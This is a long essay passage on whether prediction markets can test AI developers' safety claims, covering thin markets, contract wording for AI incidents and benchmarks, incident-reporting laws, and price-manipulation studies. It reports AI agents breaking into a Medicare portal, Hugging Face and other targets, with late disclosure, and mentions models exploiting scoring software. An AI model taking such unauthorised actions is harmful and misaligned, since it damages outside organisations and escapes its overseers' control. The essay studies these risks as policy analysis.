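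| Contract | Exchange and date of figures | Price | Volume | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best AI model, end of November 2025 | Polymarket, after settlement | Google won | $7.5 million | Accrue |
| Best AI at the end of 2026? | Kalshi, January 2026 | Gemini 51%, Grok 24% | $508,690 | Solflare |
| Which companies will have a #1 AI model by December 31? | Polymarket, May 2026 | Google 77%, OpenAI 41% | $14,200 | *Which companies will have a #1 AI model by December 31?* |
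| What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be? | Polymarket, November 2026 | $1.50–1.75 trillion: 65.5% | $319,365 | Polymarket |
| When will OpenAI achieve AGI? | Kalshi, January 2026 | Before 2028: 23%; before 2030: 40% | $507,250 | Solflare |
| OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027? | Polymarket, June 2026 | 12% | $78,000 | ClearMarket |
| Will AI regulation become law in 2026? | Kalshi, March 2026 | 32% | Not shown | Solflare |
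| ChatGPT outage by February 28? | Polymarket, early 2026 | Not shown | $99,000 | Struct |

Three of the eight markets concern model rankings, two concern AGI, and the other three concern a company's valuation, a law, and a service failure. None would help a reader judge whether "very low" is a fair description of sabotage risk.

In late 2026, the closest thing to a safety contract was a market on whether Anthropic would pause AI training. On 10 October, Polymarket gave a 40% chance of a pause by the end of the month, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026). But a company might pause because a model is dangerous, a safeguard failed, or its rivals agreed to pause too, and the price doesn't distinguish between these reasons. The price could also rise because the company was becoming more careful.

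People have asked more direct questions on platforms where nobody bets real money. Manifold has a play-money market on a loss-of-control incident, in which an AI system acts outside human control and causes at least $100 million of damage. Metaculus runs a tournament on AI and jobs with a $35,000 prize pool, as one of its staff pointed out in a comment on *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts*. Both examples suggest that interest in these questions hasn't brought in trading money.

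Volume is also a poor guide to how far a reader can trust a price today. The important figure is depth, which is how much someone can buy or sell before the price moves. Orrery's *AI prediction markets* reported $307,100 of trading in one day of April 2026 on the contract for OpenAI having the month's best model, but only $45,800 of liquidity. By late July, the equivalent contracts for December had almost no trading. Orrery's *Will xAI have the best AI model at the end of December* showed $194 of trading on OpenAI and none on DeepSeek. It also listed an unnamed "Company B" at 50 cents with no trades, so that price was a starting value rather than a forecast.

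A thin market can also leave a wide gap between the buying and selling prices. Polymarket's page on Anthropic's valuation showed 7% for the band from $2.00 to $2.25 trillion. Buying YES cost 11.1 cents, and buying NO cost 96.8 cents, which is equivalent to selling YES for 3.2 cents. If a contract on an AI incident had the same gap, a developer's claim of 4% and a critic's claim of 10% would both fall within it, so both could cite the market as support.

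### How accurate the prices have been

The Asterisk analysis started with about 194,000 markets, dropped those on subjects such as sport and crypto, and sorted the rest with AI tools. That left 6,797 markets whose forecasts might be useful to somebody, of which 5,703 had settled. It measured accuracy 7, 30 and 90 days before settlement, using the Brier score and calibration, or how closely prices matched the frequency of events (those priced at 70% should happen about 70% of the time).

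Among markets that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of the sample, those with more trading tended to be more accurate. The analysis found no statistically significant relationship in shorter markets. Contracts on AI incidents would usually run for months, so spending money to attract traders might make them more accurate. However, traders choose their markets, and they may prefer long-running questions that are easier to forecast. Only an experiment that subsidised some markets at random could rule that out.

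Growth in the industry hasn't carried over to the useful markets. Their accuracy stopped improving in early 2025, and the median volume of new ones fell from $81,000 around the 2024 election to $42,000. The author runs FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts, and expects chatbots to displace prediction markets as a source of forecasts, so he has an interest in the markets looking disappointing. He also used his company's tools to decide which markets were useful. But he describes himself as a long-standing optimist about prediction markets, and he reports some results that favour them.

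Two of his categories bear on developers' claims about risk. He counted 2,821 markets that monitor risks such as wars and bank failures, with $3.8 billion of trading. He judged these useful for following known dangers but saw no sign of them detecting one first, because a story has to be big before it attracts traders. He also counted 184 markets that test claims by governments and business leaders. A market on an AI developer's risk report would belong to this category. Two-thirds of the money in it was on the Epstein files, and most of the remaining markets were about President Trump.

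Health markets are a discouraging precedent for markets on obscure risks. When Kalshi opened in 2021, it offered weekly contracts on COVID-19 cases and vaccination, which averaged $8,000 each in trading volume. One on whether German cases would exceed 35,000 stood at 3% a week before the Omicron variant arrived, and it settled YES. The Asterisk analysis counted several big misses, which is stronger evidence than a single miss, since 3% events sometimes happen. The analysis also found no hospital system or disease agency that had used the prices.

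Cheap contracts are the hardest to assess. Eric Zitzewitz, who co-wrote the 2006 paper on reading prices as probabilities, told Fortune that some professional traders on Kalshi profit from amateurs who overestimate unlikely outcomes, as UA.News reports. Such overpricing would make a market's prices imply more risk than informed people see. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a research group, studied more than 400,000 settled Polymarket markets. Bets of at least $2,500 on outcomes priced below 35 cents paid out 14% of the time, according to Frances in *Prediction Market Odds*. Buyers would have lost money if they paid 20 cents on average and made money if they paid 10, so the payout rate alone can't show whether the prices were right.

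Neither study scores AI events separately, and it will be a long time before there are enough outcomes to produce a useful score for dangerous ones. Suppose contracts on AI incidents trade at 2 cents, implying a 2% chance, and the events happen 1% of the time. It would take about 960 independent outcomes, on average, to get 20-to-1 evidence for 1% over 2%. Until then, anyone who trusts the price of a rare AI incident is relying on how markets have done with wars, elections and interest rates.

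### Why the useful markets are thin

In *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts*, Fradkin and his co-authors explain that people trade either to speculate or to hedge, which means buying a contract that pays them when something else costs them money. Firms have shown little demand to hedge against AI's effects on jobs. Speculators have little reason to trade first, since in a market with $14,200 of total trading, being right wouldn't pay for a week of research. Their absence keeps the market thin, which deters other traders. For distant events, traders also want compensation for tying up their capital.

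The essay's remedy is for funders such as AI labs and charities to pay for the early trading. A funder can offer contracts on both sides itself and bear the losses, or it can sponsor the market by paying other traders to post competitive offers, which Polymarket already allows. The advantage over paying experts to answer a survey is that traders still risk their own money. The essay acknowledges that nobody knows how large a sponsorship needs to be. A reader commented that a few big sponsors with similar views could produce a busy market and a price that implies high confidence, without adding any information.

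An active Polymarket trader had earlier proposed a small version of the same idea, raising $55,000 to support ten AI markets for six months at $30 a day each. Polymarket was then paying about $17,000 a day in rewards across its site, but only $5 a day on whether an AI would win gold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The trader disclosed that more money on the site would benefit people like them, and offered not to trade in the sponsored markets.

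The plan relied on AI probabilities moving slowly, so that people who post standing offers are unlikely to lose heavily to sudden news. That is reasonable for a mathematics prize but not for an incident, because one announcement can take the price from 12 cents to nearly a dollar. Someone offering 10,000 contracts at 12 cents would lose $8,800 to the first person who read the news. If the chance of such news is 12%, the expected loss is about $1,060, which is covered by the reward of $30 a day, or roughly $5,500 over six months. The reward stops covering the expected loss at about 52,000 contracts, which a buyer could clear out for around $6,200, so it might keep a market going but wouldn't support large trades.

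The essay's four tests for a workable contract are verifiability, stability, robustness to gaming and attention. They also explain why it is harder to trade on AI dangers than on employment. US employment statistics easily pass the first three, and the essay suggests contracts on the roughly 830 occupations they cover. An AI break-in usually fails at least one of those three, because the victim may never mention it, no agency publishes a complete count, and a single company may control the evidence. It passes the attention test once people know about it.

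### AI systems as traders

AI forecasters could ease the shortage of traders by making research cheap. They are usually frontier models with extra software that guides them through a search and weighs the results. One FutureSearch forecast, on whether colds would halve by 2040, took five minutes, cost $8 and gave a probability of 7%. A rival system from the startup Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%, depending on how she read the question.

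AI forecasting systems have nearly caught up with the best human forecasters. In Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament of about fifty questions, humans took the first two places and Preseen's system came third. Luck matters a great deal over fifty questions, and by midsummer the same system was around fortieth in the next tournament. Two humans and two AI systems from the spring's top ten were in the top ten again. The AI systems did much better in the spring tournament than models did in the ForecastBench results on which Abaluck relied, where they only matched the median member of the public. However, the tournament entries use specialised software, and the questions differ.

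Cheap research makes smaller markets workable. Suppose a market uses Hanson's automatic market maker with *b* set at $1,000 and opens at 20%. A forecaster who correctly believes the probability is 10% expects to earn about $37 by moving the price there. That is too little to pay a skilled person for an afternoon, but it is several times the cost of an $8 forecast. The sponsor could lose at most about $1,600 per market, or $161,000 across a hundred markets on AI incidents. A foundation could therefore fund markets too small to attract human traders.

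Someone may already be using AI to trade on prediction markets at scale. The founder of one startup says his system turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, and that the easy profits have since gone. This is his own account, but easy profits would be expected to disappear if AI traders were correcting the prices.

Relying on AI traders to forecast AI incidents has two problems. First, they work mainly from public information, so they add little about what has happened inside a lab, which is where outsiders most need help. Second, many of them run on the same few models. A dozen systems built on Claude or ChatGPT may share a blind spot, in which case twelve matching forecasts would carry little more information than one. A Claude-based trader also may not be independent when the question is how dangerous Claude is.

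An AI forecaster could also replace the market entirely. It can answer questions that no contract could settle, such as the marginal risk that Anthropic assesses, and it can explain its reasoning. The Asterisk analysis predicts that most people will prefer that. But, as with Abaluck's evaluators, a reader who disagrees with the forecast can't bet against it. The cheap way to check a developer is probably to combine the two, by letting AI systems set a starting price and paying anyone, human or AI, who improves it.

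### Incidents that come to light late

A correct forecast can still lose because of the settlement rules. On Kalshi, a staff member decides whether an event meets the rules. On Polymarket, owners of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote on disputed results, and voters on the losing side forfeit some of their stake to the winners. *Mantic Monday* describes a 2025 case in which holders of YES contracts on a US–Ukraine minerals deal pushed a vote through while Polymarket's staff were away. An employee objected with two minutes left, saw that it was too late, and changed the company's recommendation to match the vote.

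Polymarket and Kalshi disagreed over whether the rapper Cardi B had performed at the 2026 Super Bowl, where she danced and mouthed lyrics without a microphone. The law firm Steptoe notes that Polymarket paid YES, while Kalshi read its own rules more conservatively. Kalshi settled a contract on the audience for the 2025 Oscars using the first figure that the *New York Times* published, although the newspaper printed a higher one the next day. A contract on an AI incident could produce similar disputes over what counts as a breach, or over whether to use a company's first statement or its correction.

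Another problem is that outsiders may not learn of AI incidents for months. Babel's Ukrainian-language article *У США страх перед штучним інтелектом затьмарив війни* reports that OpenAI's agents tried to break into four targets in May and June 2026: a university library, a US data site, an Australian health institute and a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. The attempt on Medicare succeeded, and an agent reached its files on 18 June, but OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, 84 days later. Australia's prime minister said the stolen data was not confidential. In September, Google also confirmed breaches that dated from May.

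A contract on an OpenAI agent breaking into a government system by 30 June would have settled NO despite the Medicare break-in if its rules had required public confirmation by that date. If the rules had instead allowed confirmation at any later time, the contract could never settle NO, and sellers would never get their collateral back.

A fixed grace period is better, but its length matters. For a contract ending on 30 June, a 60-day period would have ended on 29 August, before OpenAI had told the Australian government. A 90-day period would have ended on 28 September, leaving time for confirmation. Even 90 days would have been too short for a contract that ended on 31 May and depended on Google, because the period would have ended on 29 August.

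Late disclosure also distorts the price while the market is open. Suppose traders see a 20% chance of an incident by the deadline and expect companies to disclose 40% of incidents in time. A contract that pays $1 if an incident is disclosed by the deadline is then worth 8 cents. A developer that claimed a 5% risk would appear roughly in line with the market, although traders believe the risk is four times as high.

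A contract with a grace period keeps trading after the deadline, but no new event can make it pay. From 1 July, its price is therefore an estimate of the chance that a qualifying event has already happened but hasn't yet come out. If the price stayed at 15 cents through August, journalists and regulators would have a reason to ask the company what it knew.

Markets could settle using independent incident databases instead of waiting for a company to report an event, but the databases would need stricter standards than they have now. For example, the OECD incident monitor's entry *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) has an AI-generated summary and a notice that the information doesn't represent the OECD's official views. The monitor also labels the closure of a team an "incident or hazard". Researchers can reasonably track such closures, but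 they would be a bad trigger for a payout.

A sound incident contract might read as follows:

> This contract pays $1 if an AI agent operated by [named developer] enters another organisation's computer systems without permission between 1 January and 30 June 2027, and the organisation suspends a public service for at least 24 hours as a result. The developer, the organisation or a national government must confirm both facts in a public statement by 31 December 2027. It does not matter how sensitive any data is. Later corrections do not change the result.

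Requiring that a service be suspended keeps the contract from being trivial, because after 2026 some kind of break-in is very likely. Any of three parties can confirm the event, so the developer can't prevent settlement by keeping quiet. The six-month grace period would have been long enough to include both the Medicare and the Google cases. Sellers who could earn 4% a year elsewhere lose about 2 cents per dollar of collateral over those six months, unless the exchange pays interest. The dates also make clear whether incidents from before the market opened count if someone uncovers them later, which a Manifold user had asked about the loss-of-control market.

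### Capability readings that depend on method

Contracts on what a model can do don't need to wait for an accident to settle. *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* proposes some on benchmarks, or standard tests, including ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles that people can solve without instructions. In September 2026, on the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, published two scores for the model. Astra got 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard *harness*, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9% with another harness that used memory features designed by OpenAI. A contract on whether any model would reach 90% could have settled either way unless it specified the harness.

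METR's *time horizon* is a broader measure. It is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, METR measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon as 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on the method, and did not regard the figures as robust. If a contract had set its threshold at 40 hours, who got paid would have depended on the method.

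A developer's own danger threshold is no easier to use for settling a contract. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, outside experts told Fortune (2026) that the models seemed to have met OpenAI's definition of Critical in cybersecurity. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, based this view on "a plain reading". OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about whether the definition had been met. A contract that paid on the definition's plain meaning would have ended in a dispute. If it had paid on OpenAI's declaration instead, the company would have decided the outcome.

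It would be better to arrange the measurement together with the contract:

> This contract pays $1 if [named evaluator] reports that [named developer]'s model took control of a simulated company network in at least five of ten attempts. Before trading opens, the evaluator fixes the network, the harness and the budget per attempt, and gives the exchange a sealed copy. It tests the developer's most capable model on general sale on 1 November 2027 and publishes a single count of successes by 15 December. Refusals and attempts that exploit the scoring software count as failures.

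The contract would fail the test of stability unless a sponsor paid the evaluator in advance. It would cover only models on sale, and it would settle NO if a model had the skill to attack the network but refused. Its price would therefore reflect the danger to outsiders from what the company sells, but would leave out the more capable models that its own staff use.

### Reporting laws as settlement sources

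Official acts are easier to check. Kalshi's *AILEGISLATION*, which sets out the terms of its contract on federal AI law, names the Library of Congress as the source and excludes revisions made to the record after the contract expires. These terms settle whether a bill became law, but not whether the law is about AI in the sense the contract requires. In May 2025, President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers intimate images, including those made with AI. Robinhood's *AI regulation becomes federal law in 2025* later showed the contract still trading at 1 cent, so the Act evidently hadn't triggered a payout.

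Kalshi's contract for 2026 listed the restrictions that would count, including bans on building large language models, limits on their training, and bans on particular uses. A federal law that only required developers to report incidents would seem not to count. So even a well-drafted regulatory contract can leave out the legal change that would most help outsiders judge the risk.

California, New York and the European Union have laws that require AI developers to report serious incidents. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a limit of 72 hours. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious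 incidents without undue delay, and a voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

Under these laws, the reports go mostly to governments. California exempts them from its public records law, and EU officials have to protect confidential information. An exchange can't settle a contract on a filing it isn't allowed to see. Reports may also come late, because California's 15-day deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI took almost a week to find and stop its own agents, according to Babel.

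The definitions also leave out much of what happened in 2026. Under SB 53, loss of control over a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Medicare break-in would probably not have qualified on that ground, however quickly OpenAI discovered it. A contract on SB 53 reports could therefore settle NO even if many break-ins occurred that year.

California does have to publish an anonymised summary of the reports each year from 2027. A contract could pay if the first summary records at least one critical safety incident, which would be a fair test of the industry's claims as a group. It couldn't test one company's claims, because the summary won't name companies. For that, the best available source is a court:

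> This contract pays $1 if California's attorney general files a civil action in a California court between 1 January and 31 December 2027 alleging that [named developer] failed to report a critical safety incident as SB 53 requires. The court's docket determines whether the contract pays. If the case is later amended, dismissed or settled, the result does not change. An agreement without a filed complaint does not count.

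Anyone can check a court docket, and it will still be there after the contract expires. But the price would be a forecast of enforcement, and an attorney general might be busy, cautious or unaware of the incident. A rise from 2 cents to 15 would be good reason to question the company about its reporting, while a price that stayed at 2 cents would be weak evidence that the company's models were safe.

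## Experiments on whether a trader can push a price

A developer that wants its models to look safe could bet against an incident until the price fell, then cite the low price as evidence. This is *price manipulation*, which means trading to move a price rather than to profit from the event. Interfering with the event itself is a separate problem.

Suppose a contract on a serious incident trades at 10 cents, and 10% is the correct probability. The market runs on Hanson's automatic market maker, with *b* set at $10,000. To push the price down to 2 cents, the developer has to buy 16,946 NO contracts, which cost $16,094. If the incident doesn't happen, the contracts pay $16,946 and the developer makes $852. If it does happen, the developer loses everything it spent. In dollars, the expected loss is

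$$0.1\times 16{,}094-0.9\times 852\approx 843.$$

So the developer can cut the market's estimate by four-fifths for an expected loss of $843. Raising *b* to $1 million multiplies the dollar amounts by 100, to an expected loss of $84,300 and an outlay of $1.6 million. A company with $10 billion in annual sales takes in $84,300 about every four and a half minutes. A one-week halt to a product that sells $1 billion a year would cost the company about $19 million in sales, so pushing the price would be worth the expected loss if it lowered the chance of a halt by half a percentage point.

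These figures assume that nobody trades against the developer. If other traders restored the price to 10 cents every day and the developer pushed it down again, the expected cost over 30 days would be $25,300 in the smaller market and $2.5 million in the larger one. If the incident happened, the developer would lose about $480,000 or $48 million, respectively. The cost of keeping the price low therefore depends on how quickly and how fully other traders correct it.

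### Pushes that faded within hours

Camerer (1998), in *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?*, tested this at racetracks by placing bets of $500 and $1,000 on horses and then cancelling them. He compared each horse with another at similar odds. The bets visibly moved the odds but had almost no net effect on other people's betting. Some bettors apparently took a large bet as a sign of inside knowledge and others did not, and their reactions roughly cancelled out. Because Camerer withdrew the bets, he measured only their effect on other bettors, and not the direct effect of money left in the market, as a developer's would be.

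Rhode and Strumpf (2006), in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, describe 11 planned trades that one of them made on the Iowa Electronic Markets during the 2000 US presidential election. The trades were about ten days apart, and the money was left in the market. A digit of the previous day's Dow Jones index determined which party to back, so the trades carried no information. They took place late in the evening, when few people were watching, to give the price changes the best chance of lasting. The trades totalled $3,116, or about 2% of the market's volume. On average, they raised prices by about 4% of their level in the first half hour. Half of that rise had gone within two hours, and all of it within twelve.

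Rhode and Strumpf also studied two apparent attacks on TradeSports, an online exchange, during the 2004 election. On 15 October, a single investor's sales drove the market's implied chance of George W. Bush's re-election from 54% to 10% in three minutes. Within a few more minutes, the price was statistically indistinguishable from its earlier level. In the other apparent attack, in September, the price fell 13 points and took about 45 minutes to recover.

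The October trader put in about $20,000 and would have lost more than a tenth of it by buying back immediately. The price recovered almost at once, but the *Wall Street Journal* covered the episode, and a full-page advertisement there would have cost $200,000. If the trader wanted publicity, the attack was a cheap way to get it.

Rhode and Strumpf studied a longer record, the open betting on elections in New York between 1880 and 1944. They found 46 newspaper accusations of foul play, of which 19 alleged real attempts to move the odds and the rest sham bets or bluffs. In presidential races, prices usually returned to their earlier range within a couple of days. When the sample included state and city races, prices were still above their earlier range five days after alleged Democratic attacks. This suggests that the effect of a push lasts longer in smaller markets, though an accusation doesn't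 prove an attack, and real news may have caused some of the movements.

In laboratory markets, researchers can be certain that some traders have a motive to manipulate the price, because they create that motive. In an experiment published in 2006, Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter paid some participants to push the price up. The final prices were no less accurate, because the other participants became choosier about the offers they accepted. In such experiments, though, the problem is simple and each participant has some of the information needed to solve it, whereas outsiders trading on an AI incident may have none.

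### A wall of orders

The most expensive attempt on record was on Intrade, a large exchange that has since closed, during the 2012 US presidential election. *Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure* (Rothschild and Sethi, 2015) examined every trade in the election market over two years, across 6,300 accounts. One account, which had placed more than a third of all the money bet on Mitt Romney to win, lost $6.9 million.

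The trader kept large standing orders to buy Romney contracts and sell Obama ones. Anyone who wanted to move the price had to fill all those orders first. On election day, Intrade's price barely moved for hours while prices on Betfair, a larger exchange, moved sharply. As voting ended in Colorado, the last swing state to close its polls, the trader withdrew the orders, and Intrade's price jumped to match Betfair's.

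The trader's motive is not publicly known. Rothschild and Sethi doubt that the trader was hedging or trying to profit in the stock market, and think the aim may have been to help Romney's fundraising, morale and turnout. In another draft, they call the attempt "modestly successful", but note that the market as a whole forecast the election well.

If the trader were an AI developer, the method would be more worrying than the loss. Standing orders cost nothing until somebody trades against them, and they can hold a price steady through bad news. Rothschild and Sethi could see the distortion because Betfair was pricing the same event, but a contract on an incident at one lab might trade on only one exchange. A large developer could also afford the loss. The wealthy backer of a candidate spent almost $7 million on a contract that could at best have helped the candidate slightly, and a large AI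 developer could have much more at stake.

### Small pushes that lasted two months

In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) ran a far larger experiment on 817 Manifold markets, many of them about AI. They randomly assigned each market's price to be pushed up five points, pushed down five points, or left alone. They traded between December 2023 and April 2024, recorded prices every hour for 30 days, and checked them once more after 60 days.

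The trades opened a ten-point gap between the markets they had pushed up and those they had pushed down. The gap was still about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60. By contrast, the effect of Camerer's bets vanished within about 20 minutes.

Several differences could explain this. Horse races end within minutes, and regular bettors roughly agree on what the odds should be. A sudden 44-point fall in a president's chances looks like a mistake, while a five-point change could be somebody's honest opinion. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that very large pushes fail because they aren't credible. They also think their experiment understates the danger, since they made only one trade in each market and a determined manipulator could keep trading.

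In their model, each trader bets on her own belief but may adjust it towards the market price, which is why some pushes last. In a simulation with 11 traders who ignored the price when forming their beliefs, trading eventually undid about 40% of a push, compared with none when traders fully adopted the price as their belief. Trading undid more of the push when there were more traders or when they agreed more to begin with.

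The experiment fits this pattern. In markets with an above-median number of traders, 33% of the push had faded after a week, compared with 17% in the other markets. Where Metaculus had a forecast on the same question, 47% had faded, compared with 23% where it didn't, though that difference was only weakly significant. Rasooly and Rozzi didn't assign these features at random, so busy markets may resist pushes for some reason other than their number of traders.

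A contract on an AI incident would probably have the features that made price pushes last: few traders, wide disagreement among them, and no polls to check the price against. The most prominent outside figure might be the developer's own risk rating, which would pull traders towards the number the developer wanted. An independent forecast published beside the market could help for the same reason that Metaculus seems to have helped on Manifold.

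The largest trade in the main experiment, however, was worth only $2 in charitable donations, the only thing Manifold's play money could be turned into, so traders had little financial reason to correct the prices. Rasooly and Rozzi therefore ran a second experiment on 110 Manifold markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars. They pushed each price by four points, at an average cost of $15.72, and followed it for six days. Prices recovered somewhat faster than in the main experiment, but the difference could have been chance. Among markets where someone had traded in the previous day, the recovery was about 51% with play money and 43% with cash.

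That is too little money to settle whether larger rewards bring faster corrections. In Rasooly and Rozzi's model, pushes last longer in high-value markets, because undoing them takes more capital than cautious traders want to risk and because an expensive trade looks better informed. Nobody has tested that prediction with a large randomised experiment. The sample also had fewer prices near 0% or 100%, since those are expensive to move on Manifold, so the results are least informative in the range where contracts on an AI incident would probably trade.

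### Paying other traders to be right

Some economists think a manipulator can make a market more accurate. In his blog post *Rah Price Manipulators*, Hanson explains that a manipulator's trades are unrelated to the likely outcome, like random bets. People who bet at random lose money on average, and their losses attract better-informed traders, who do more research than they otherwise would.

Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, model a manipulator who has a target price and is worse off the further the market ends up from it. Other traders don't know the target, but they know its average and allow for it, so the average target has no effect on the price. For example, if traders know that a developer usually pushes prices down by three points, they add three points back.

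Other traders are still uncertain about the manipulator's target. The more that target varies, the more the manipulator's trades depart from what others expect, and the more an informed trader can earn by betting against them. In the model, raising this uncertainty can make prices more accurate on average, once traders have had time to respond to the possibility of manipulation. A particular push can still mislead people when it happens.

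When the developer pushes the price from 10 cents to 2, its expected loss of $843 equals the other traders' expected gain from restoring the price. That gain would pay for about a hundred of the $8 AI forecasts that FutureSearch produced. In the larger market, traders who correct the price would gain $84,300 from each push.

They would also need much less capital than the developer. Moving the price from 2 cents back to 10 takes only $852 of YES contracts, because YES is cheap at those prices. The developer has to put up $16,094, about 19 times as much, to undo that trade. At low prices, a few people of modest means could therefore counter a rich company's trades, at least for a while.

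However, traders have to be willing to lose their stake nine times out of ten. An earlier version of the model, in Hanson and Oprea's *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy* (2004), assumes that traders don't mind risk and can obtain information through effort. Real traders may be unwilling to lose many bets before winning one, especially if the exchange ties up their money for a year.

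The argument applies to an AI developer only if other traders at least suspect its motive, have money to bet against it, and hold information that doesn't come from the developer. The first condition is easy to meet, since everyone knows a developer would like its models to look safe. The second is plausible if someone subsidises the market. The third will often fail, because the developer controls most of the evidence about its own models.

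### When the manipulator knows the most

A falling price may mean that the developer is manipulating the market, or that someone inside has seen good safety results. Suppose traders think these are equally likely, and that the true risk is 10% if the developer is manipulating and 2% if an insider is selling. Their best estimate is then 6%, so they buy until the price reaches 6 cents. If the developer was manipulating, it has lowered the price by four points even though the traders acted reasonably.

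*Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, by Yiling Chen and co-authors, uses Hanson's market maker to study a trader who has private information and also gains something outside the market if the price ends up where she wants it. When everyone knows about this incentive, she can often still prove what she knows by making a trade that would be too expensive for someone bluffing. When others are unsure whether she has such an incentive, and it would be large if she did, no trade can establish trust, and the market loses some of her information.

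To illustrate the proof, suppose a developer's risk is either 2% or 10% and only the developer knows which. With *b* at $10,000, a developer with a 10% risk loses an expected $843 by pushing the price to 2 cents. It will bluff if convincing traders that its risk is 2% is worth $2,000 to it. A developer with a 2% risk can respond by pushing the price further, to about 0.55 cents. A bluffer would lose an expected $2,000 by going that far, which equals what it would gain. The safer developer gives up only about $114 in expected profit.

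This stops working when the outside gain is large. On an exchange whose lowest price is 0.1 cents, a developer with a 10% risk expects to lose at most about $3,700 by pushing the price all the way down. If it has more than that to gain from being believed, it will bluff, and developers of both kinds will push the price to the minimum. Even with *b* at $1 million, the maximum expected loss is only about $370,000. Traders could still correct the price with their own information, but they would learn nothing from the developer's trades.

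Hanson and Oprea's argument is therefore strongest when outsiders can learn about the event. That condition holds fairly well for a contract on whether California sues a developer, because lawyers, journalists and former officials all know something relevant, but not for a contract on the result of a secret safety test.

### What it costs to get a price quoted

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*, linked 173.7 million real-money trades from 2024 and 2025 to 6,990 news articles. They found 44,976 price movements of at least five points that came with unusually heavy trading in one direction. Over the three days after these movements, journalists quoted the affected markets' odds about 33% more often than at comparable times. The same news could have moved both the price and the coverage, so this doesn't show that traders can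 get a market's odds into the news by moving its price.

A market's existing prominence predicted whether journalists would quote it much better than the size of its price movement did. Obscure markets took little money to move, but journalists rarely quoted them. Ibrahim and Zaki calculated the amount of trading per quoted movement by dividing the typical amount of trading behind a five-point movement by the share of such movements that journalists quoted within a week. For example, if a movement takes $10,000 of trading and journalists quote one in a hundred, each quoted movement takes $1 million of trading on average. The result was between $0.7 million and $1.0 million for markets at every level of prominence.

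A manipulator could lose less than this sum, because the money buys contracts and some of them may pay out. The sum is also an average across past price movements, few of which may have been manipulation. But that amount is well within a large developer's budget.

Obscurity gives an AI market less protection than these results suggest. A developer that has pushed down the price of an obscure contract can quote that price in its own safety report, without waiting for a journalist to notice it. If a regulator has promised to act on the price, it matters even if nobody quotes it. A tripwire on a thin market would attach large consequences to a price that costs little to move, a combination that is rare on Polymarket.

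A competitor could also trigger a pause by pushing the price up from 10 cents to the 20-cent tripwire. With *b* at $10,000, this would cost $1,178 up front, with an expected loss of $367. In low-priced markets, creating a false alarm is much cheaper than creating false reassurance.

### Making a push more expensive

A larger subsidy makes every push cost more and increases the reward for correcting it, but the sponsor's risk grows in proportion. *b* would have to be about $228 million for one push from 10 cents to 2 cents to cost the developer an expected $19 million, the same as the week of lost sales. A sponsor that opened the market at 10 cents could then lose up to $525 million. A smaller subsidy can be enough if traders correct the price often, because the developer has to pay again after each correction.

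A regulator could make manipulation more expensive by acting on the average price over 30 days rather than the price at a single moment. If traders corrected every push within an hour, the developer would need about 720 pushes to keep the price low for the whole period. With *b* at $10,000, its expected loss would rise from $843 to about $607,000. An attack like the one on TradeSports in October 2004 would barely change a 30-day average.

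*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) examines Polymarket's very short contracts on cryptocurrency prices. Traders holding these contracts had been buying or selling the cryptocurrency itself just before settlement, to move the price that decided who got paid. The manipulation fell sharply after Polymarket began to settle on a time-weighted average price. But these traders needed to distort the price only briefly, and averaging does much less against pushes that last. On Manifold, more than two-thirds of the average push remained after 30 days, so a monthly average would have removed less than a third of it.

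Position limits restrict how much each person can stake, and the Iowa markets set theirs at $500. Under the same cap, with *b* at $10,000, a developer would need 33 accounts to push the price from 10 cents to 2, while two accounts could restore it. The cap would do little to stop a competitor from raising a false alarm, which would take only three accounts. It would also limit the best-informed traders, and it works only if an exchange can tell who is behind each account.

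Exchanges are getting better at detecting manipulation. NPR's *Polymarket has investigated 'dozens' of election-related cases* (2026) reports that Polymarket has a team of 16 and a surveillance system that produces hundreds of alerts a day. Its head of investigations described looking for bursts of trades from the same device through four or five accounts. But people can trade anonymously on Polymarket's international exchange, and the federal regulator has left most of the policing to the exchanges.

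Secrecy about who is trading also harms markets that nobody has manipulated. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, had participants act as managers who could base decisions on market prices. When the market contained manipulators, the managers made too little use of the information in the price. Suspicion of manipulation had a similar effect and led to worse decisions, even when there was no manipulation. A developer facing an unwelcome price of 20 cents might therefore not need to trade. It could suggest that a competitor had pushed the price up, and hope that regulators would ignore the price.

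Naming the largest holders would make such claims easier to check. Around 1900, New York newspapers printed the names and stakes of people who bet thousands of dollars on elections, including party officials. The favourite for president still almost always won. If an exchange disclosed that a developer held $1.6 million of NO contracts on its own incident, traders could allow for its motive, as they do in Hanson and Oprea's model. Readers could also compare the stake with the developer's revenue. For a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion, $1.6 million is less than an hour and a half of revenue.

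## Developers' staff as traders, and developers' control over the event

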